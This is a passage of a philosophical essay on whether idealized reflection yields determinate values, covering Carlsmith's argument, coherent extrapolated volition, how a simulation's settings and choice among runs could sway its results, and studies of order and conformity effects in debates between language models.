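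Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model with similar components in 2021. It scores a position by how well the theory accounts for the person's commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the commitments remain to the original ones. The model makes explicit that the result depends on how these three criteria are weighted. In science, we might favor simple theories because they have predicted well. A theory of what to value makes no comparable predictions, so it's unclear what would justify one weight over another.

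Millgram argues that reflective equilibrium suits some subjects much better than others. It works for grammar because a language is a shared tool, so its rules can't stray too far from what its speakers find correct. It makes sense for Rawls's political project because institutions need to seem reasonable to the people who live under them. In both cases, a social purpose limits which equilibria are acceptable. One person's values lack that external check. Even in grammar, Millgram notes, finding the best set of rules may take too much computation. We would then have to settle for a good set, and two careful people could settle for different ones.

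He suggests that a person who reaches equilibrium should treat this as a signal to try out alien and critical views, not as proof that she is right. Doing so could also test for path dependence. If she seriously adopts a critic's outlook for a while and later returns to her old position, that position depends less on her original route than it would if she stayed with the critic.

### Carlsmith's argument about choosing the procedure

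In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that idealization leaves a person's values indeterminate, because no neutral standard identifies the right procedure. He imagines a robot programmed with a fixed goal of making paperclips. We could improve its knowledge and intelligence while checking that the goal stayed the same, but we wouldn't need to idealize it to discover its values, since we could read them in the program. Human values are a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits that idealization is supposed to make coherent. We therefore can't choose a procedure by asking whether it preserves a person's values, because on this view her values are whatever the procedure produces.

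Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She will think it opened her eyes if she reads it, and that she escaped a kind of brainwashing if she doesn't. "Full information" seems to include the novel, yet she may reasonably refuse to treat the egoist she would become as an authority on what matters to her. Carlsmith also thinks that even if she eventually reads every book, the order may affect where she ends up, much as meeting a particular partner can change someone's city, friends and politics.

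A person can't choose a procedure for reflection from the facts alone, because the facts don't determine how much weight she should give to simplicity, or whether to reflect with more empathy or more detachment. Advocates of idealization often say that it should remove bias, but if there is no independent truth about values, it is unclear what counts as a bias.

She might instead use the procedure she now prefers. But her preferences about procedures may conflict, and they might change with the weather or with what she has recently read. Relying on them also makes them immune to criticism, because if using her preferred method led her to conclude that she should give up something she loved, she could take that as a reason to doubt the method.

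Using the procedure that a person's idealized self would prefer doesn't help either, because we need a procedure to identify that self. Many procedures would produce a self who approves of the procedure used. For example, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could be glad of the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't end the problem. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, we can ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or whether another group should have reviewed their work. Carlsmith concludes that a person has to decide for herself which hypothetical selves to trust, and how far. In making that decision, she partly creates her values instead of only discovering them.

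Sobel's rationale for idealizing is a partial reply. If the purpose of idealizing is to give people an accurate idea of their options, we don't need to add empathy, calm or a committee of copies unless they help with that. This leaves fewer decisions about the procedure, but the remaining ones still matter, because an accurate idea of two lives may depend on which life comes first, and the egoist novel might itself be part of an accurate picture.

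Another reply is that a person can improve in small steps. Someone tired and ill-informed can be confident that a rested, better-informed version of herself would judge better, and can let that version choose the next improvement. She never has to specify the whole procedure in advance. The argument is persuasive for the first steps, but even if each version trusts the next, the first might be appalled by the hundredth. The order of the steps could also matter, because becoming more detached first might make her less interested in becoming more sympathetic.

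Carlsmith considers two ways to soften his conclusion. Many procedures might converge. Even if they don't, almost none of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would still be a mistake for him. This moderate version of his argument, in which idealization rules out many values but can leave several, is more defensible. How many it leaves is partly an empirical question about how people change when they reflect.

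One difficulty for Carlsmith's positive view is that a final choice governed by no standard may seem no better than tossing a coin. He answers that someone who makes such a choice isn't indifferent between the options, as she would be with two identical cans of soup, but admits that he has no full account of the difference.

### What to do with several endpoints

If several acceptable paths of reflection lead one person to different values, a cautious response is to count only the values that all of them agree on. These shared values will be consistent if each path's endpoint is consistent, but there may be very few of them. If each path independently has a 95 percent chance of reaching the most common answer to some question, twenty paths will all reach it only 36 percent of the time, and a hundred paths less than 1 percent.

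Relaxing the rule to count what most paths agree on can bring back inconsistency, as majority voting did for List's three government ministers. The views that all three shared were consistent, but the ministers agreed only that taxes shouldn't rise and that the government can't afford everything.

In their post, crazy88 and a co-author suggest instead using a parliament to estimate one person's values for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for guiding AI by what people would want on reflection. Versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, would vote and trade with one another. No single version has to live every life, so the parliament avoids the problems with amnesia. But someone has to choose its members and voting rules. They warn that a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible lives would drive the person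 insane. The agenda could also determine the outcome, as it can in any legislature.

A more permissive response treats every acceptable endpoint as good enough. A person may become a devoted scientist or a devoted parent, and neither life has to be a mistake. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, describes two choices that test this view. In the first, a person will prefer whichever life she chooses, so permissiveness seems sensible. In the second, marriage would give her such high standards that she would prefer being single, while staying single would give her more relaxed standards, and she would prefer being married. She will regret either choice, and telling her that both are permissible doesn't help.

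Permissiveness also removes much of the adviser's appeal. People who wonder whether to abandon a religion usually want to know whether it would be a mistake, and on this view it may be a mistake only relative to some of the acceptable paths. Someone whose values are still unsettled can reasonably think she has nothing to lose by following one of the paths anyway, in case they do converge. But someone with firm convictions could lose something she cares about deeply in exchange for the result of a path that has no better claim than the others.

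Moral realists can hold that good paths of reflection converge because they lead to a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Idealization then has a clear purpose, which is to make reflection more accurate. Sobel discusses an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which we change a watch's battery because the time is a fact that the watch can show incorrectly. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would not have this reason to change the battery. A realist can likewise treat a divergent path as inaccurate.

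The realist has to give up the idea that a person's desires make things good for her, and with it the easy explanation of why she should care about her good. He also needs a way to recognize good paths of reflection before knowing where they lead. If "good" just means "leads to the truth", good paths converge by definition, but the definition doesn't help us identify them. Convergence wouldn't prove realism. People might agree after long reflection because they share a human psychology, and beings with a different psychology might reflect just as carefully and agree on something else.

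## What a person simulating reflection would have to choose

Philosophers can argue about ideal reflection without specifying exactly how it would run, but anyone who wants a computer to carry it out must choose every setting, including those that seem too minor to discuss. These choices began to matter in practice when writers on AI proposed that a powerful AI should pursue what people would want on reflection, because what they ask for today may rest on mistakes.

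### Two proposals for extrapolating values

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so we can say that Fred really wants box B. It is much harder to say how Fred, a hunter-gatherer, would want someone to program an AI. He would need years of education first, and Yudkowsky accepts that the different people Fred might become would probably write different programs.

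Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". Where people's extrapolated wishes spread apart, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait for real people to decide. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut down. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the idea with the same limit, that the AI acts only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree.

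The proposal therefore allows for reflection to have more than one answer. But it still needs a first procedure for extrapolating people's wishes, which would then determine what procedure people would prefer to replace it with. Yudkowsky says that different acceptable first procedures might all lead to the same final one, or to several, each of which would select itself. He would accept any of these as long as the future is a good place to live, and he acknowledges that the programmers' choices would make a huge difference. His answer is reasonable if people could recognize a good future by standards they already hold, but less reassuring if each procedure also changes the standards they would use to judge the result.

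Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took a more literal approach. The simulator would place a detailed computer model of a human in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources and let it think. The AI would then adopt whatever values the simulated person eventually settled on. Christiano claimed that this was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

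*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's proposal hides decisions about values inside decisions about implementation. For instance, a person may think best in particular physical surroundings, so someone has to decide which sensations to simulate. The essay suggests that each such decision could strongly affect what the person concludes after hundreds of simulated years. This is a conjecture, but watching people deliberate for a weekend couldn't rule it out.

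### Which settings have a neutral value

A simulator has to supply everything on the right-hand side of Y = f(V, R, s, m, T, u) and a rule for combining individual views into one answer. We call a setting neutral if it treats all participants and all options alike.

| Setting | Most defensible value | Is it neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | everyone now alive, weighted equally | partly |
| Speaking order | random, with a new draw for each run | yes |
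| Order of arguments and questions | random | yes, once someone has fixed the list |
| Facilitator | random draw from a pool, or no facilitator | no |
| Information | everything true and relevant | no |
| Stopping time | when views stop changing | no |
| Decision rule | simple majority | yes for two options, no for more |

A random order is neutral because it gives nobody an advantage before the draw, but the result of any one run may still depend on the order. If Ann, Ben and Cara draw lots to decide which two transport projects to compare first, and then vote honestly, each project has a one-in-three chance of winning. The draw doesn't show which project the town should build.

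Yudkowsky would include everyone because programmers deserve no more say than anyone else, and because leaving people out would give them a reason to fight over the starting point. This is a strong argument against including only some adults, but it doesn't settle how to extrapolate the wishes of a six-month-old, whose mind doesn't yet contain a wish to become an adult. Yudkowsky would also start with humans and admit chimpanzees only if the humans' extrapolated wishes favored it, so chimpanzees would have no say in the decision.

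Facilitators are harder to choose neutrally because even a random draw comes from a pool of people who may all lean the same way. Without a facilitator, the most confident participants may dominate the discussion. The simulated environment can also do a facilitator's work, such as prompting participants to summarize what they have agreed on.

The phrase "everything true and relevant" doesn't settle what is relevant or how to present it, so the simulator would have to judge both. They would have to decide, for instance, whether to include the egoist novel from Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*.

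Anyone who stops the simulation when views stop changing must choose how small a change counts as none, and for how long, so the rule is less neutral than it looks. Simulated people need not get tired or go home, which removes some bad reasons for settling. But a group that settles on one view might have been able to reach another, as with the two residents in DeGroot's model.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters and both options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. With three options, majorities can form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Majority rule also ignores how much people care. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, but the simulator would then have to choose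 how to measure strength.

### Choosing among honest runs

Even with every setting fixed, a simulator can influence the answer by choosing which run to report. Suppose average support for a proposal is 45 percent over many runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points and a roughly normal distribution. The highest of n runs is then expected to show

45 + 7 × eₙ,

where eₙ is the expected largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 30 runs, eₙ is about 2.04, so the best run is expected to show about 59 percent.

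| Number of runs | Expected highest support | Expected lowest support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 51% | 39% |
| 10 | 56% | 34% |
| 30 | 59% | 31% |
| 100 | 63% | 27% |

Nobody tampered with these runs, and a skeptic who repeated the best one with the same random numbers would get 59 percent again. Reproducibility therefore doesn't protect against this kind of selection. The runs can also differ for reasons other than path dependence. If each run uses a new random group of 50 from a public with 45 percent support, support across the groups will have a standard deviation of about 7 points before anyone speaks.

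A person running the simulation can also select results without meaning to. She may take a surprising result for a software error, change something harmless and try again, but accept the first result that looks sensible. If a majority in favor looks sensible to her, about 24 percent of runs will satisfy her, and she will need about four attempts on average.

Averaging all 30 runs would show that support is about 45 percent, with a standard error of 1.3 points. But the simulator could still choose among settings, such as the briefing. Suppose there are ten defensible briefings, and average support under them also varies around 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The expected average under the most favorable briefing is then about 56 percent, and more runs would only make the estimate of that figure more precise.

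### Speaking order in groups of language models

Researchers can already run groups of language models thousands of times while changing one setting, which they can't do with people. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one stronger model in a team with two copies of a weaker one. The team discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds, speaking in a fixed order, and the majority of final answers became the team's answer. The researchers used 798 questions and ten pairings of models.

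They then looked at questions on which the stronger and weaker models had disagreed when asked separately, and on which the team adopted one side's answer. The team adopted the stronger model's answer 80 percent of the time when that model spoke first and 59 percent when it spoke last. These disagreements made up about 45 percent of all questions, so the order changed which side won on roughly one question in ten, yet the team's accuracy fell only from 68.8 to 66.4 percent. Questions of values have no answer key, so not even a small drop in accuracy would reveal the effect of order.

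Going later is sometimes an advantage. Xu and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Zhang and others, in which models wrote their opinions independently and the researchers varied only where each opinion appeared in the text the models then read. Opinions placed later had more influence. In the three-person park committee, the advantage also shifted to the last speaker once the members wrote their numbers down in advance.

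Moral questions also produce large order effects. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used the 1,000 dilemmas that had most divided users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their first verdicts at the same time, they agreed on 66 percent of the dilemmas. When Claude went first, GPT agreed with it in the first round nearly 90 percent of the time. When GPT went first, Claude agreed only 40 percent of the time, so seeing GPT's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree.

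Having the models answer simultaneously removed the speaking order but favored the model that changed its verdict less often. GPT changed its first verdict in 3 percent of its simultaneous debates with Claude, while Claude changed its own in 28 percent. In debates between GPT and Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT changed its verdict in 0.6 percent and Gemini in 41 percent. GPT was the least likely of the three to change its verdict when the models answered simultaneously, but the most likely to conform when they took turns. A person choosing between these two apparently fair formats for a simulation would also be choosing which model's moral views prevailed.

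Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so they can't tell how many verdicts would have changed on a second run with the same settings. They also note that newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

Some order effects fade as a debate continues. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Order significantly affected average attitudes in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All the agents began further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether an opinionated agent or the neutral one had opened. The researchers still chose one order for their main debates, with the neutral agent first and the Democrat last, which avoided a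 partisan opening but always gave the same party the last word.

### Starting majorities in groups of language models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how much the starting majority matters. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate between two AI systems about a scientific or technological question, then deliberated as judges. The researchers instructed some judges to hold a correct general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. They kept the order of presentation fixed and reversed the starting majority by changing only one judge's belief.

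After reading the debate, judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 percent. Panels that required consensus reached the right answer 82 percent of the time if they started with a correct majority. The overall average implies a figure of about 6 percent for those that started with a mistaken majority, assuming equal numbers of each. One judge's starting belief therefore largely determined the decision.

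The pressure to conform also depends on the size of the majority. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B conformed to a mistaken majority 70 percent of the time when six other agents opposed it, but 33 percent of the time when three did. The effect is less regular in other models. Under a different procedure in the same study, Qwen2-72B conformed more often when one of the six opponents disagreed with the rest.

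*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of a model's seven peers gave the correct answer.

| Peers who gave the correct answer | Small models conform | Medium models conform | Large models conform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Small and medium models mostly kept conforming until the mistaken answer lost its majority. The large models conformed less throughout, which suggests that a simulation with more capable models might depend less on which answer starts with the majority.

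### Why models can't settle what people would conclude

People and language models respond differently to their peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* contrasts its smaller models with humans, for whom one ally is enough to overcome the majority's influence. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared group discussions and found that models moved toward their peers' answers more strongly than people did. A simulation made of such models could therefore show more path dependence than a human group would. It could also show more agreement, but that would not mean the agreed answer was better supported.

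Models may also respond to arguments differently than people do. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges went from 41 to 58 percent correct after reading a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4, with its implanted beliefs, went from 52 to 51 percent. Part of the difference may be that the researchers had instructed the models to hold a belief, whereas people were free to drop a mistaken hunch. Anyone who simulates a person by describing her to a model faces the same difficulty, because the description has to convey how firmly she holds each view, and that may determine whether she ever changes her mind.

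Most of these experiments also used questions with correct answers, where it makes sense for a model to defer to a better-informed peer. The same amount of deference may not be appropriate on a question of values.

A better simulation might copy individual people closely enough to avoid these problems. Researchers could test it by simulating a short human deliberation, such as the New Haven poll, and comparing the changes in opinion with the real ones. But no human group has deliberated for a hundred years, so they couldn't check the later stages this way. A model that accurately reproduces a weekend of deliberation might still go wrong over a longer period, as even good weather models do.

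### Safeguards and the discretion they leave

Randomizing the settings and publishing every run would prevent the person running the simulation from presenting the best of 30 runs as typical. Readers would see the average of 45 percent and the full range, and could tell whether the results fall into two clusters. But that person would still choose which options to draw from. If the pool contains eight briefings about economics and two about rights, most runs will concern economics even if the draw is random.

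Someone also has to choose how to turn the distribution into a decision. In the example, the proposal fails if the decision follows the average of the runs, but has a 24 percent chance of passing if it follows one run chosen at random. Yudkowsky half-jokingly offers to roll thirteen dice for the AI's random numbers. Rolling dice would stop anyone from picking the numbers, but the outcome might then depend on the roll.

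A more cautious rule is to act only on conclusions that hold across paths, as Yudkowsky's treatment of spread suggests. The simulator then has to choose how much agreement is enough. In the example, support falls below half in about 76 percent of runs. This is a firm rejection if the threshold is 75 percent, but the question stays open if it is 80 percent. She can also make agreement easier to find by asking a vaguer question. For example, most of the student groups that chose principles of justice agreed on a guaranteed minimum income, but not on the amount.

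Under this rule, whatever happens by default prevails while a question is undecided. Suppose simulated citizens are divided over building a road through an untouched forest. Keeping both options open means leaving the forest alone for now, which is what one side wanted. The rule is most useful for avoiding irreversible mistakes and least useful when waiting itself does harm.

Fixing the settings in advance prevents the simulator from changing them after seeing a result she dislikes. This works better for an assembly than for a simulation, because 90 people can't easily meet in secret, while a simulator could privately try a thousand settings and then announce the one whose result she liked best as her plan. If a public lottery held after the announcement supplied the random numbers, she couldn't know exactly how the official run would go, but she could still know which briefing usually favors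 her side.

Settings fixed in advance may also contain mistakes, so Yudkowsky wants the first procedure to be able to rewrite itself. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. A single veto gives the judge little power to shape the outcome. But if the programmers respond to each rejection by changing the settings and rerunning the simulation, the judge ends up choosing among outcomes, much like the simulator who kept looking for software errors.

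Letting opponents choose the settings deals most directly with the suspicion that the simulator has rigged them. Yudkowsky proposes a version of this as a thought experiment, in which he asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and then follows that advice himself. This rules out advice such as "do what I believe", since the programmers would apply it to their own beliefs. But he is still the one imagining what his opponents would accept.

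Real opponents could each choose a briefing, a facilitator and a stopping rule, and publish every run. If their averages agreed, it would be hard to attribute the result to who chose the settings. If supporters' settings produced 56 percent and opponents' settings 34, the 22-point gap would roughly measure how much the choice of settings matters. Someone would still have to decide who counts as an opponent and what to do about the gap. The two sides may also share an assumption that neither thinks to vary. For example, the rival politicians who reviewed the EuroPolis briefing may all have accepted its focus on economics.
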